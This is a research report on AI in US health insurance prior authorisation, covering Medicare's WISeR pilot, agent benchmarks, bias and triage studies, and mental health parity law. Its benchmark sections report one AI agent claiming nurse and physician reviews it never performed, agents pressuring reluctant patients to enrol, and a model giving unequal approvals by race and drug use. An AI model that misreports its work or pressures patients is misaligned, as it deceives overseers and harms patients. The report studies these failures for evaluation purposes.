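CMS also planned to exempt doctors who usually meet the criteria. The suggested threshold was approval of 90% of a doctor's requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gave July 2026 as the start date for these exemptions.

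### How CMS pays the companies

CMS pays each company a share of the money Medicare saves when a refused request never leads to a paid claim. The saving is the average amount Medicare paid for such claims in the region over the previous 12 months. CMS then subtracts a percentage for claims that its usual contractors would have refused. A company can earn only one payment for the same combination of patient, treatment and doctor within 120 days, and it must return the money if the denied claim later succeeds on appeal.

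The digital rights group EFF, which sued CMS for its records, puts the companies' share at up to 20%. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for the group, Cohen (2026) also reports from the records that a low quality score, which reflects speed and accuracy, reduces the payment by only 5–10%.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for a treatment that costs Medicare $1,000 and refuses 200 of them. Doctors resubmit 80 of the 200 and win approval. Another ten patients have the treatment anyway and win their appeals, which leaves 110 refusals that count as savings. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 20% share and the 10% cut. The 3% is CMS's own illustration.)

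| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 110 treatments at $1,000 each | $110,000 |
| After subtracting 3% for claims Medicare would have refused anyway | $106,700 |
| The company's 20% share | $21,340 |
| The same share after a 10% cut for low quality | $19,206 |

The company earns nothing for the requests it approves. If it wrongly refuses 30 more patients and none of their doctors resubmits, it receives $24,444 for the 140 refusals after the full 10% cut. That is about $3,100 more than it would have earned from the original 110 with no cut. In this example, the full cut outweighs the gain only if there are 12 or fewer extra refusals.

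CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes, which is a far bigger threat than losing 10%. The company also pays for reviewing resubmitted requests, but this discourages only refusals that doctors are likely to contest. If a doctor doesn't contest a mistaken refusal, the company keeps its payment unless an audit finds the mistake.

The formula also excludes what Medicare spends on other care in place of the refused service. A New Jersey doctor told Tahir that by the time one patient's back procedure was approved, the patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care. If the company had permanently refused that request, the formula would have counted the price of the procedure as a saving and left out the hospital bill.

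### Errors and delays in the first months

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, has a spinal injection every few months at a clinic two and a half hours away. When he arrived in February, he learned that he needed approval. He had to return about a month later, and travelled ten hours in total for one injection.

Several doctors described refusals that did not match their records. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had written four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company refused the procedure because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details. AI may have caused the errors, but a hurried human reviewer could also make them. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the company that handles reviews for Oklahoma, said he had not heard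 of any AI hallucinations.

Friese also said that Humata gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. This figure excludes cases where Humata finds that the data doesn't support approval, so it isn't an overall approval rate.

CMS was already worried by February. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes letters that it sent to four of the six companies:

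| Date | Company and state | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working by its extended deadline |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent |
| 17 March | Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials |

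Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical faults and a late start, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews. Haste seems to have caused much of the trouble, since CMS announced the programme only about six months before it began. Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was not ready and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Even so, Ohio clinicians complained in March about long waits, including one of more than six weeks for the tracking number a doctor needs to bill.

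### Approval rates and response times

According to records EFF obtained, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. For comparison, PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* reports that Medicare's usual contractors approved just under 75% of requests in an older programme for hospital outpatient procedures. In KFF's analysis, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025, though those requests covered a much wider range of care.

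Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* attributes most of the company's denials to incomplete documents. That is plausible in the first weeks of a new system, and some of the doctors whose requests were denied probably won approval later. But CMS questioned the company's denials, and a denial over paperwork still makes a patient in pain wait for care.

The figures on speed conflict. Virtix says its average response time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. Yet in April, the University of Washington's hospitals, which send their requests to Virtix, reported waiting 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal injections. Both could be right, because Virtix may stop counting when it makes a decision, while a hospital has to wait until it receives the answer and the tracking number. In Arizona, doctors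 with approval were refused payment because the tracking number often came days later. In a June letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for separate figures on the time to a decision and the time to a tracking number.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington, had severe back pain and could not leave the house. The company refused him an injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could walk again after the injection, according to the office of Senator Maria Cantwell. Cantwell opposes WISeR and her office presumably chose a striking case, but the company's reversal suggests that he already qualified when it refused him.

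Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, told Tahir that the programme aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care", and that Arizona's payment backlog was being resolved. He did not comment on the rushed schedule. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Cantwell that excessive delays were unacceptable and that he would work with her office to fix them, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*.

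### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in November. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients there had 15% fewer spinal injections than expected and almost 20% fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the study could not yet show whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary.

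Delays may explain some of the drop. If every injection were delayed by four weeks, the six-month total would fall by 4/26, or about 15%, even if every patient eventually had one. But that whole loss would fall in the first three months, and the researchers still found a gap after that. Delay alone therefore probably doesn't explain the drop, unless waits kept getting longer. Refusals, patients who gave up and doctors who stopped requesting approval could all have contributed. Some patients may also have gone elsewhere for treatment, as Curry was thinking of doing in Kansas.

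The study also can't show what the AI contributed, because CMS introduced prior authorisation, AI and the savings payments at once. Prior authorisation can reduce treatment without AI or savings payments. After Medicare's usual contractors began reviewing certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, six-monthly spending on these procedures fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023.

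### Attempts in Congress to stop it

Members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills against WISeR before it began, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. The House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to ban spending on it, but Congress left the ban out of the spending law it passed in early 2026, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* explains. The Republican-majority committee approved another ban in June 2026, but the bill containing it stalled.

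In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a resolution to repeal WISeR. In July, a Senate motion to take up the resolution failed 46–50 along party lines. Democrats argued that WISeR delays care for older people (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

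WISeR is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026. Opponents could try to add a ban to the next spending law, and Democrats take control of both houses in January. CMS has said it may add treatments and regions in later years, although Sutton said in June that it was not considering any changes to the list.

### What an evaluation would need to measure

CMS plans an independent evaluation and intends to track decisions, appeals, doctors' and patients' experiences, and outcomes such as emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. An evaluation of an earlier programme for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides found no harm on similar measures. But such measures would miss someone like Edgerly, who was stuck at home in pain, so Bair wants CMS to also measure pain, mobility and quality of life.

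To count abandoned care, evaluators would have to follow every refused or delayed request and record whether the patient eventually received the treatment, a different one or none. They would also need to look for patients whose doctors never sent a request, for instance by comparing treatment rates for the same condition in the pilot states and in similar states outside the pilot.

Appeals alone would be a poor guide here too, so evaluators would need a blind check of a random sample of refusals and approvals. CMS could isolate the effect of the AI and the payments by randomly sending some requests to its usual contractors and comparing the results.

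Differences between patient groups may appear only after the first decision. Suppose the company wrongly refuses requests for 50 patients at a large hospital and 50 at a group of small practices. The hospital has enough staff to resubmit 45 of the requests, while the small practices can resubmit only 15. If every resubmission succeeds, five hospital patients and 35 patients of the small practices go without treatment, although the initial error rate was the same. The company is also paid for seven times as many wrongful refusals at the small practices. Evaluators would therefore need to compare final outcomes by income, race, language and type of practice.

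Bair also proposes that companies name in each refusal the exact criterion the patient failed to meet, and state whether the reason was a missing document, lack of medical necessity or a requirement to try another treatment first. CMS could then check whether a company was adding "try first" rules that are not in Medicare's coverage criteria.

### If a similar scheme covered therapy

Under the same payment method, a company would have little reason to review single therapy sessions. A 20% share of a hypothetical $150 session is $30, much less than a clinician's review is likely to cost. Refusing a course of 20 sessions would earn $600, so a company would have reason to concentrate on long courses of treatment, as Optum did with ALERT. Therapists who work alone may also have little time to resubmit requests, and a depressed patient may not press them to.

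A primary-care-first rule could be profitable in the same way. If CMS's formula applied, the company would earn a share of the cost of each psychiatrist's appointment a patient did not have. The formula would not subtract the cost of visits to the family doctor, or of a hospital stay if the patient got worse. A fairer formula would use the total cost of the patient's care over the following year and pay nothing for patients who dropped out of care.

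A three-day response would usually arrive before the next weekly session, but a patient could miss two or three sessions during a wait of 15 to 20 days. Long waits would be harder for intensive programmes because their approvals are short. At three days a week, an approval for 12 days of treatment lasts four weeks. With a 20-day wait, the programme would have to apply for more days early in the second week, before it had much progress to report.

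Letting the therapist treat the patient first and reviewing the claim before payment would avoid that gap, but a therapist with a small practice might not be able to wait weeks for the money. An insurer could reduce the risk by paying for sessions until it reached a decision and not reclaiming the money if it then refused further treatment. The insurer would pay for some unnecessary sessions, but it would also bear the cost of a slow review, instead of the patient or the therapist.

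## Tests of AI agents on insurers' review work

No public study tests how well AI decides requests for mental health care under an insurer's rules. Researchers have tested AI on an insurer's general review work in a simulator, on written coverage rules, and on judging how soon psychiatric patients need to be seen. Nearly all of these tests use invented patients.

### A simulated insurer

The most complete test is *χ-Bench*, or CHI-Bench, which Chen, Metelski and colleagues released in May 2026. They built a simulator of 20 health care administration programs and had AI agents (language models that can operate software) work through 75 cases. The agents were given a handbook of 1,290 documents to follow, including anonymised policies from real institutions. There were 25 cases each for the insurer's side of prior authorisation, the clinic's side, and care management, in which a nurse phones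 patients and plans their support.

On the insurer's side, the agent played several staff roles in turn. It took in the request, checked the plan's rules, reviewed the records as a nurse and then as a physician, recorded a decision and sent a letter. Some cases started partway through, including four that began with a peer-to-peer call. The simulated process continues to appeals, but these 25 cases ended with a decision or a request for more information. In one, the agent had to check nine criteria before approving an overnight sleep study for a 52-year-old man who might have sleep apnoea.

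An attempt passed only if automatic checks of the simulator's records and an AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, both accepted it. Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with three attempts at each case. These are some of the results:

| Model | All cases passed | Insurer cases passed | Insurer cases passed three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 41.3% | 40% |
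| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 34.7% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4% | 17.3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 32.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

An agent that approves the right treatment but leaves something out of the letter fails, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that the other patients all got the wrong decision. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) divides 135 similar tasks into 1,698 subtasks, an average of about 12.6 each. An agent that got each subtask right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about half of the tasks. The best whole-task success rate in *HealthAdminBench* was 36.3%, while the best subtask rate was 82.8%.

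A health care worker who had not helped build χ-Bench completed 13 of the 15 cases they tried, including four of five on the insurer's side. With one person and 15 cases, this success rate is only a rough estimate, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (about 60% to 98%) is well above the best agent's 28%.

The ranking of the models is less certain. When Chen and colleagues had a different model, GLM-5.2, regrade the attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 21.8% and GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. The original grader may have favoured a model from its own family, although a human who checked nine attempts agreed with 66 of the grader's 69 judgements.

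Since these tests, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4. These models are probably better at this work, but a newer model doesn't always do better on a particular task. Opus 4.7, for example, came out after Opus 4.6 but passed fewer than half as many of the insurer attempts.

### Where the agents failed

The agents did worst on insurer cases that they should have put on hold to ask for more records. Across all 30 combinations, they passed about 3% of attempts at these cases, compared with 31% where the right decision was approval and 17% where it was denial. A failed attempt could have ended in the wrong decision or in none, so these rates do not show whether the agents leaned towards approving or denying.

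A South Korean study found a similar weakness in a simpler task. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models on 222 cases, which they had to classify as eligible, ineligible or impossible to determine under the national rules on cancer drugs. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. The models correctly identified at least 86.5% of the eligible and ineligible cases, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of those that were impossible to determine.

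These models often failed to ask for more information, which is the safe response when a request doesn't contain enough to decide it. This matters for a diagnosis-code flag, because a request that contains only F32.A (unspecified depression) can almost never be decided.

Chen and colleagues attributed 31% of the 1,831 failed attempts at insurer cases in χ-Bench to poor clinical judgement, where the agent found the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The agent skipped a required step in 22% of the failures, misused the software in 18%, and misread the policy in 17%. They counted no fabrications on the insurer's side, but their definition must be narrow, because one agent's report on a cataract case described a nurse's review and a physician's sign-off that the agent had not carried out.

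Across all 75 cases, the agents also opened on average only 29% of the policies they needed. When the researchers removed the handbook's procedures, GPT-5.5's pass rate on insurer cases fell from 32.0% to 17.3%, while removing the medical library hardly changed it. Insurers may therefore improve results more by writing clear procedures than by giving the model more medical knowledge.

None of the insurer cases falls in a mental health category. Almost half concern surgery, and most of the rest concern imaging, diagnostic monitoring or specialty drugs. In care management, six of the 25 patients have mental health conditions such as depression, PTSD, anorexia or schizophrenia. Most of the 25 at first refuse to join the programme. In 337 failed attempts, the agent kept rephrasing its offer until a reluctant patient agreed.

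The care management scores are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues passed an agent in these cases only if it got the patient to agree without pressure. But they describe a handbook rule that treats a clear refusal as final, so an agent that followed the rule could fail.

### Differences between patient groups

Missing clinical detail can also make a model rely on things that should not affect the decision. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o act as an insurer's reviewer and choose between a flap of tissue from the forearm and a cheaper skin graft for patients with tongue cancer. The patients all had the same cancer and differed only in details such as age, race and drug use. The researchers ran each profile 100 times.

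| Patient | Flap approved, few clinical details | Flap approved, tumour details added |
|---|---|---|
| Asian man, 30 | 73% | 99–100% |
| White man, 30 | 60% | 99–100% |
| Black man, 30 | 30% | 99–100% |
| No smoking, alcohol or drugs, 55 | 43% | 100% |
| Smoker, 55 | 18% | 90% |
| Heavy drinker, 55 | 16% | 77% |
| Illicit drug user, 55 | 28% | 60% |

These gaps show that race changed the model's answer when the medical facts did not settle it. Either operation could be reasonable on the few details in the first version, so the gaps are not evidence of wrongful denials. The direction of the gap changed when the prompt also described patients as having high socioeconomic status, with the model approving the flap for 57% of Black patients and 24% of white patients.

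The added details removed the racial gap, but they included a statement that the flap would work better, which almost gave GPT-4o the answer. It still refused the flap to 40% of the drug users. When given few details, it had often justified such refusals by doubting that these patients would manage the aftercare. If an insurer used such a model to review addiction treatment, almost every file would include a history of drug use. GPT-4o is an old model, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but an insurer could easily run the same test on its own system.

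### Judging psychiatric urgency

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how more recent models judge psychiatric urgency. Each chatbot received 112 invented cases and, for each one, had to choose between routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment.

The chatbots rated 5.5% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23 of these errors, the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. It had often identified that the patient was getting much worse but gave too much weight to the absence of active suicidal intent or violence. All the other errors, 97.1% of the total, overstated the urgency. Accuracy was lowest, at 19.6%, for patients who needed to be seen within a week.

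Overrating urgency is safer for the individual patient, but it can fill the appointments that sicker people need. The chatbots rated 80.4% of the cases that needed an appointment within a week as more urgent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, where 500 need routine care, 300 need an appointment within a week, 150 within two days and 50 immediately, that rate would add about 241 people to the 200 who need to be seen within two days.

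When two clinicians rated the same case, they chose the same level 63.1% of the time. They disagreed most about the two middle levels, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors there may be reasonable judgements. But the chatbots were still least accurate on the within-a-week cases when the researchers used only cases on which at least 75% of the clinicians agreed.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a fairly similar order and differed mainly in their cut-offs between levels. An insurer could correct for this by moving the cut-offs. It could also move them too far and save money by sending fewer people to specialists, without changing the model. The chatbots' stated confidence would not help the insurer decide which cases a human should check, because it was high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

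Each chatbot in this test received all the relevant facts in one message, typically of more than 500 words, which real patients rarely provide. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested general emergency triage by checking models' ratings at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Information after the patient's opening complaint did not improve the ratings. If models behave the same way in psychiatry, someone with bipolar disorder who first says they feel low might get the same rating even after describing a week without sleep.

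### Why past decisions are a poor answer key

Each of these tests needs a set of correct answers, which insurers can easily take from their own past decisions. Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, trained a model to predict denials from 99,079 synthetic claims, of which 27.4% were refused or only partly paid. Given one denied claim and one paid claim, the model assigns the denied one a higher risk of denial about 90% of the time.

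A score for agreement with the insurer's decisions is useful to a billing department, which wants to know what the insurer will do, whether or not the insurer is right. The same score can be badly misleading as a measure of whether care is necessary. Suppose an insurer denied 270 of 1,000 claims, 90 of them wrongly. A model that copied every decision would score 100% while repeating all 90 mistakes, and one that corrected those mistakes would look worse because it would score only 91%.

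Appeal results have a similar problem. Mello and colleagues point out that a tool predicting which appeals will succeed may learn from how the insurer treated earlier appeals. An insurer that rejects good appeals would then appear to have few denials worth contesting.

*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) proposes the better question of whether a denial should be overturned under the law or the plan's policy. The answers in χ-Bench are similarly based on written policy. This approach separates mistakes in applying a rule from the insurer's habits, but it can't show that the rule is fair, since a model could get full marks for correctly applying an unlawful visit limit.

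### AI on both sides of a request

Clinicians are also using AI to fill in forms, justify treatment and write appeals. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, tested three mid-priced models on 45 invented cases, nine of them psychiatric. They scored the 135 letters out of 12 for clinical accuracy, completeness, style, the argument for the treatment, the record of earlier treatments, and whether the letter anticipated the insurer's objections. They then checked the letters for administrative details that insurers often want.

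| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 12 | 11.69 | 11.98 | 11.82 |
| Letters with a billing code | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Letters stating how long approval should last | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Letters with a follow-up plan | 7% | 27% | 9% |

Awan and Raza deliberately left the insurer's criteria out of the prompt. All nine of Claude's psychiatric letters got full marks, compared with five of GPT-4o's. In 16 cases, the insurer would want proof that cheaper treatments had failed, and GPT-4o fully addressed this requirement in only eight of them.

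The administrative gaps should be fairly easy to fix, because a clinic's own software already holds the billing codes. The clinical scores call for more caution, because a program did the initial scoring and the manual audit checked for marks it had wrongly withheld but not for marks it had wrongly given. The researchers found no invented clinical facts, but they checked only five letters in detail by hand, and the prompt supplied a complete history. They also didn't test whether the letters would win approval.

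Patients may eventually have their own AI agents. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents acting as a patient's advocate. The agent must get the patient's permission before acting and find out which plan pays. It fails if it reaches the right result by an invalid route.

Chen and colleagues also put an AI agent on each side of the same request. GPT-5.5 had completed 30.4% of 23 cases when it did only the clinic's work. When a second GPT-5.5 agent acted for the insurer and both sides had to pass every check, no case succeeded. In most cases, the physician's decision was not finished. Neither agent requested a peer-to-peer call in the five cases that needed one, though calls took place in two others.

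In practice, the problem may be too much communication. *Administrative AI* (2026), a Peterson Health Technology Institute report on a workshop with insurers, health systems and technology companies, describes automated exchanges that some participants called "bot wars". One clinician said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

PHTI estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40–50 and the clinician $20–30. If AI halved those costs but tripled the number of rounds, the total cost would rise by half. PHTI has not yet found evidence that AI has reduced costs system-wide. Better letters could also lead to more approvals and higher spending, which may be good or bad depending on whether patients needed the treatment.

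Some newer tools are designed to settle the request during the appointment. In PHTI's example, a doctor asks for 18 physical therapy sessions and learns from the software that the insurer would approve 12 immediately. The doctor can still argue for 18. But if a therapist accepted a similar offer for psychotherapy, the patient would lose sessions without a denial to appeal. The same could happen after a call from one of Optum's care advocates.

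### Evidence from real use

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians on the records of 39,375 real emergency patients, a less tidy test than invented cases. The best models agreed moderately with the physicians about urgency, but none agreed closely enough to be used alone. The models did better when the problem had a clear location in the body, which is little help in psychiatry. The study was retrospective, so the models' ratings did not affect anyone's care.

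Evidence from tools that do affect care is much thinner. In a pilot with Cleveland Clinic, Optum Rx reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. These are the companies' own results, and they concern prescription drugs. Fewer appeals could mean fewer wrongful denials, which the drop in paperwork denials makes plausible, but appeals would also fall if doctors gave up on them. WISeR is a larger real-world trial, but CMS introduced AI together with a new approval requirement and new payments, so the effect of the AI is hard to separate from theirs.

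The χ-Bench results can't fill this gap because the benchmark's agents had to handle a whole case, while the tools that insurers described to MACPAC usually just approve a request or pass it to a clinician. Software can do that narrower job well even if it would fail the full test, provided it reliably refers the cases it can't decide to a clinician. Insurers could measure this from their own records, but Mello and colleagues report that many do not document their models' accuracy or test them for bias. Fewer than a quarter tell clinicians when they have used AI, so a therapist whose request is denied often can't know whether a model was involved.

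## Mental health parity law as a limit on primary-care-first rules

The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 bars insurers from limiting mental health care more strictly than medical care. It does not require an insurer's software to be accurate, so a patient can challenge a primary-care-first rule without measuring how often it is wrong. A rule that applied only to psychiatrists would almost certainly break the law, but a rule for all specialists is much easier to defend, even if its software sends more mental health patients than other patients to primary care.

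### The legal test

A requirement to see a family doctor first is a nonquantitative treatment limitation, a limit on care that isn't expressed as a number. *Parity in mental health and substance use disorder benefits*, the federal regulation as published online in the eCFR, allows an insurer to apply such a limit to mental health care only if the processes, strategies, evidence and other factors behind it are "comparable to, and are applied no more stringently than" those it uses for medical care. The comparison covers one class of benefits at a time, and appointments with a network psychiatrist and a network cardiologist belong to the same class.

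The limit must comply with parity law both as written and in operation. In one of the regulation's examples, a plan breaks the rule even though its written policy complies. The plan states that it follows independent clinical guidelines when deciding which drugs need approval, and it does so for medical drugs. But for a drug that treats opioid addiction, it requires a new approval every 30 days, which the guidelines do not support.

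The 2008 law also bans any limit that applies only to mental health care. The regulation's closest example to a primary-care-first rule involves an employer that offers a few counselling sessions through an employee assistance programme. Staff must use up those sessions before the main health plan will cover mental health care, but medical care has no similar condition. The regulation describes the programme as a "gatekeeper" and prohibits the arrangement.

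### Two referral rules compared

A plan might require a primary care visit before a patient sees a psychiatrist but let patients book a cardiologist or dermatologist directly. This rule fails under parity law for the same reason as the counselling requirement. The law does not allow a limit that applies only to mental health care, even if the insurer has a good reason for it, such as a shortage of psychiatrists.

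The insurer could try to avoid the ban by extending the rule to dermatologists. It would then have to show that it chose psychiatry and dermatology by a standard it also applies to other specialties. Suppose it requires referrals for any specialty with an average wait over 30 days, and patients wait an average of 45 days for a psychiatrist, 40 for a dermatologist and 50 for a neurologist. If the insurer exempts neurologists, it has applied its standard more strictly to psychiatry than to a medical specialty with a longer wait.

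A second plan requires a primary care visit before any specialist. As written, this rule probably passes. Whether it passes in operation depends on details that a patient may never see:

- Software might release cardiology referrals at once while a nurse reads every psychiatric one.
- Heart patients might keep direct access to their cardiologist after one referral, while psychiatric patients need a new referral every few months.
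- The plan might expect a family doctor to try an antidepressant before referring a patient for depression, without expecting anything similar for medical conditions.

The Department of Labor lists requiring a cheaper treatment to fail first as an example of a treatment limitation. Carve-outs make differences between the limits on mental health care and those on medical care more likely.

Insurers and patients may also disagree about which medical service is the right comparison. If the plan lets patients go straight to a physical therapist but not to a psychologist, the insurer might say it treats psychologists like cardiologists. A patient could reply that weekly psychotherapy has more in common with physical therapy. The Labor Department used physical therapy as one of its comparisons in the ALERT case, which ended in a settlement.

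Parity law allows an insurer to be more lenient with mental health care than with medical care. UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage referral rule, which exempts mental health providers, would therefore not violate the law even if it covered Medicare.

### A neutral algorithm with unequal results

Parity law is harder to apply when a plan uses one algorithm for every specialty, with the same cut-off and the same kinds of data, but reroutes twice as many psychiatric patients as heart patients. None of the regulation's 13 examples of nonquantitative limits concerns an algorithm. The basic test compares methods, so unequal results alone do not prove a violation, though they give a regulator reason to look for one.

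Part of the difference may be justified, since a family doctor can treat many people with mild depression. But diagnosis codes may also tell the software less about psychiatric patients. In this invented example, independent specialists assess 1,000 patients of each kind:

| | Cardiology | Psychiatry |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the specialist | 700 | 400 |
| Of those, sent to primary care | 35 (5%) | 80 (20%) |
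| Patients who don't need the specialist | 300 | 600 |
| Of those, sent to primary care | 210 (70%) | 420 (70%) |
| Everyone sent to primary care | 245 (24.5%) | 500 (50%) |

Most of the gap in the last row comes from the patients' different needs. If the software had missed only 5% of the psychiatric patients who needed a specialist, it would still have sent 440 people to primary care. The patients' best parity argument is that the software missed 20% of the psychiatric patients who needed a specialist, compared with 5% of the heart patients who did. If the insurer would have rejected software that missed 20% of heart patients but accepted that rate in psychiatry, it applied a weaker safety standard to mental health care. The insurer could answer that it used identical software for everyone and that psychiatric need is harder to predict. The basic test does not clearly settle who is right.

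### What the 2024 rule would have added

The Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury strengthened the test in September 2024 with a rule that required plans to collect data on how each limit affects access to care. If the data suggested that a limit contributed to a material difference in access between mental health and medical care, this would be a "strong indicator" of a violation, and the plan would have to act.

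In an example in the regulation, a plan can approve hospital stays for one, three or seven days. The plan usually approves one day for psychiatric patients and seven for medical patients. It complies only because, after finding this difference, it updates its criteria and approves similar periods for both.

The 2024 rule suggests collecting data on denial rates and on the number of claims approved for a lower level of care than requested. The second figure roughly counts rerouted patients, who don't appear in published denial rates. An insurer could still defend a difference between mental health and medical care if it came from recognised, independent clinical standards, so software based on published guidelines would be easier to defend than software trained on claims.

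The rule also restricted the use of historical data. It treated a plan's data as biased if they came from a period when the plan was violating parity law and if they systematically disfavoured access to mental health care, unless the plan corrected them. If Optum's ALERT denials broke the law, as regulators alleged, an insurer could not have trained a routing model on them without first correcting the data.

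### Suspension and replacement

The ERISA Industry Committee, which represents large employers, sued to block the rule in January 2025. That May, the three departments announced that they would not enforce it (Department of Labor, *Statement of U.S. Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2025). The suspension covers only the provisions that were new in 2024 and lasts until 18 months after a final decision in the lawsuit. Even with a final decision on 31 December 2026, it would last until mid-2028. The departments also encouraged states to take the same approach.

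The 2008 law and the 2013 regulation still apply, so the psychiatrist-only rule remains illegal. The suspension mostly affects the plan with a neutral algorithm, because regulators no longer enforce the duty to measure differences in results or the presumption that a large difference indicates a violation.

In March 2026, the departments told the court that they would propose a replacement by 31 December instead of defending the rule, according to *DOL Signals Continued MHPAEA Enforcement Amid Rulemaking Reset*, a summary by the law firm AGG. The proposal does not appear to have been published by 5 December. NABH (2026), an association of behavioural health providers, posted a web page on 30 November with a title that refers to comments on a proposed parity rule, but the comments are undated. They probably concern the proposal that preceded the 2024 rule.

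### The comparison that plans must write down

Since 2021, a separate statute has required plans and insurers to document a comparative analysis of each nonquantitative limit. For a primary-care-first rule, the analysis would have to explain why the plan requires a referral, which specialties the rule covers, what evidence supports it and how it works in practice for both mental health and medical care. Regulators can demand the analysis, and NFP's *Departments Release 2025 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2026) advises employers to be ready to give it to plan members too.

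According to CMS, every analysis that regulators reviewed for their 2022 report was insufficient when first submitted. Several years later, CMS again found none sufficient at first submission. The Labor Department also found many analyses incomplete, particularly for plans with carve-outs.

An employer that buys routing software from a vendor has to explain the vendor's method. AGG notes that a vendor's process for steering or reviewing claims may be part of the limit, even if the vendor owes no legal duty to plan members. If the vendor won't reveal what its model relies on, the employer may be unable to show that the limit is lawful. Large employers therefore have good reason to ask about the model before signing a contract.

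### The September 2026 bulletin

On 8 September 2026, the Labor Department's Employee Benefits Security Administration (EBSA) told its enforcement staff which parity problems to concentrate on. Rosanes (2026), in *Mental health parity enforcement is live*, lists three areas:

- blanket exclusions that apply only to mental health and substance use treatment
- medical necessity standards and reviews before, during and after treatment
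- networks, including how clinicians join them and what they are paid

A referral rule could fall under the review process. EBSA says it may also investigate other limits, particularly when members complain. But rerouted patients may not get a denial letter that would prompt them to complain.

The agency also published a list of warning signs. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration narrows mental health parity enforcement focus* reports that they include slower approvals for mental health care, and staff handling mental health requests by hand when software handles medical ones. In past cases, insurers corrected this second difference by extending their automated approval systems to behavioural care. Parity law can therefore encourage insurers to automate mental health reviews. This would help patients if the software only sped up approvals, but the list doesn't make the software's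 other decisions lawful.

The bulletin gives patients no enforceable rights. Lawyers quoted by Rosanes add that a warning sign is not automatically a violation, and that a plan can still face a private lawsuit even if it documents its response to a warning sign.

EBSA's wider priorities could matter as much as the list. In a separate 2026 bulletin, the agency told staff to focus on conflicts of interest and on conduct that enriches plan administrators. A company that earned more by keeping patients away from psychiatrists would fit that description fairly well, though investigators would need evidence of how it was paid.

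### How often regulators act

The latest report to Congress covers August 2023 to July 2025. These counts come from NFP and from Crowell & Moring's *Tri-Agencies Release Fourth Mental Health Parity Report to Congress* (2026):

| | Labor Department | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Letters requesting analyses | 42 | 43 |
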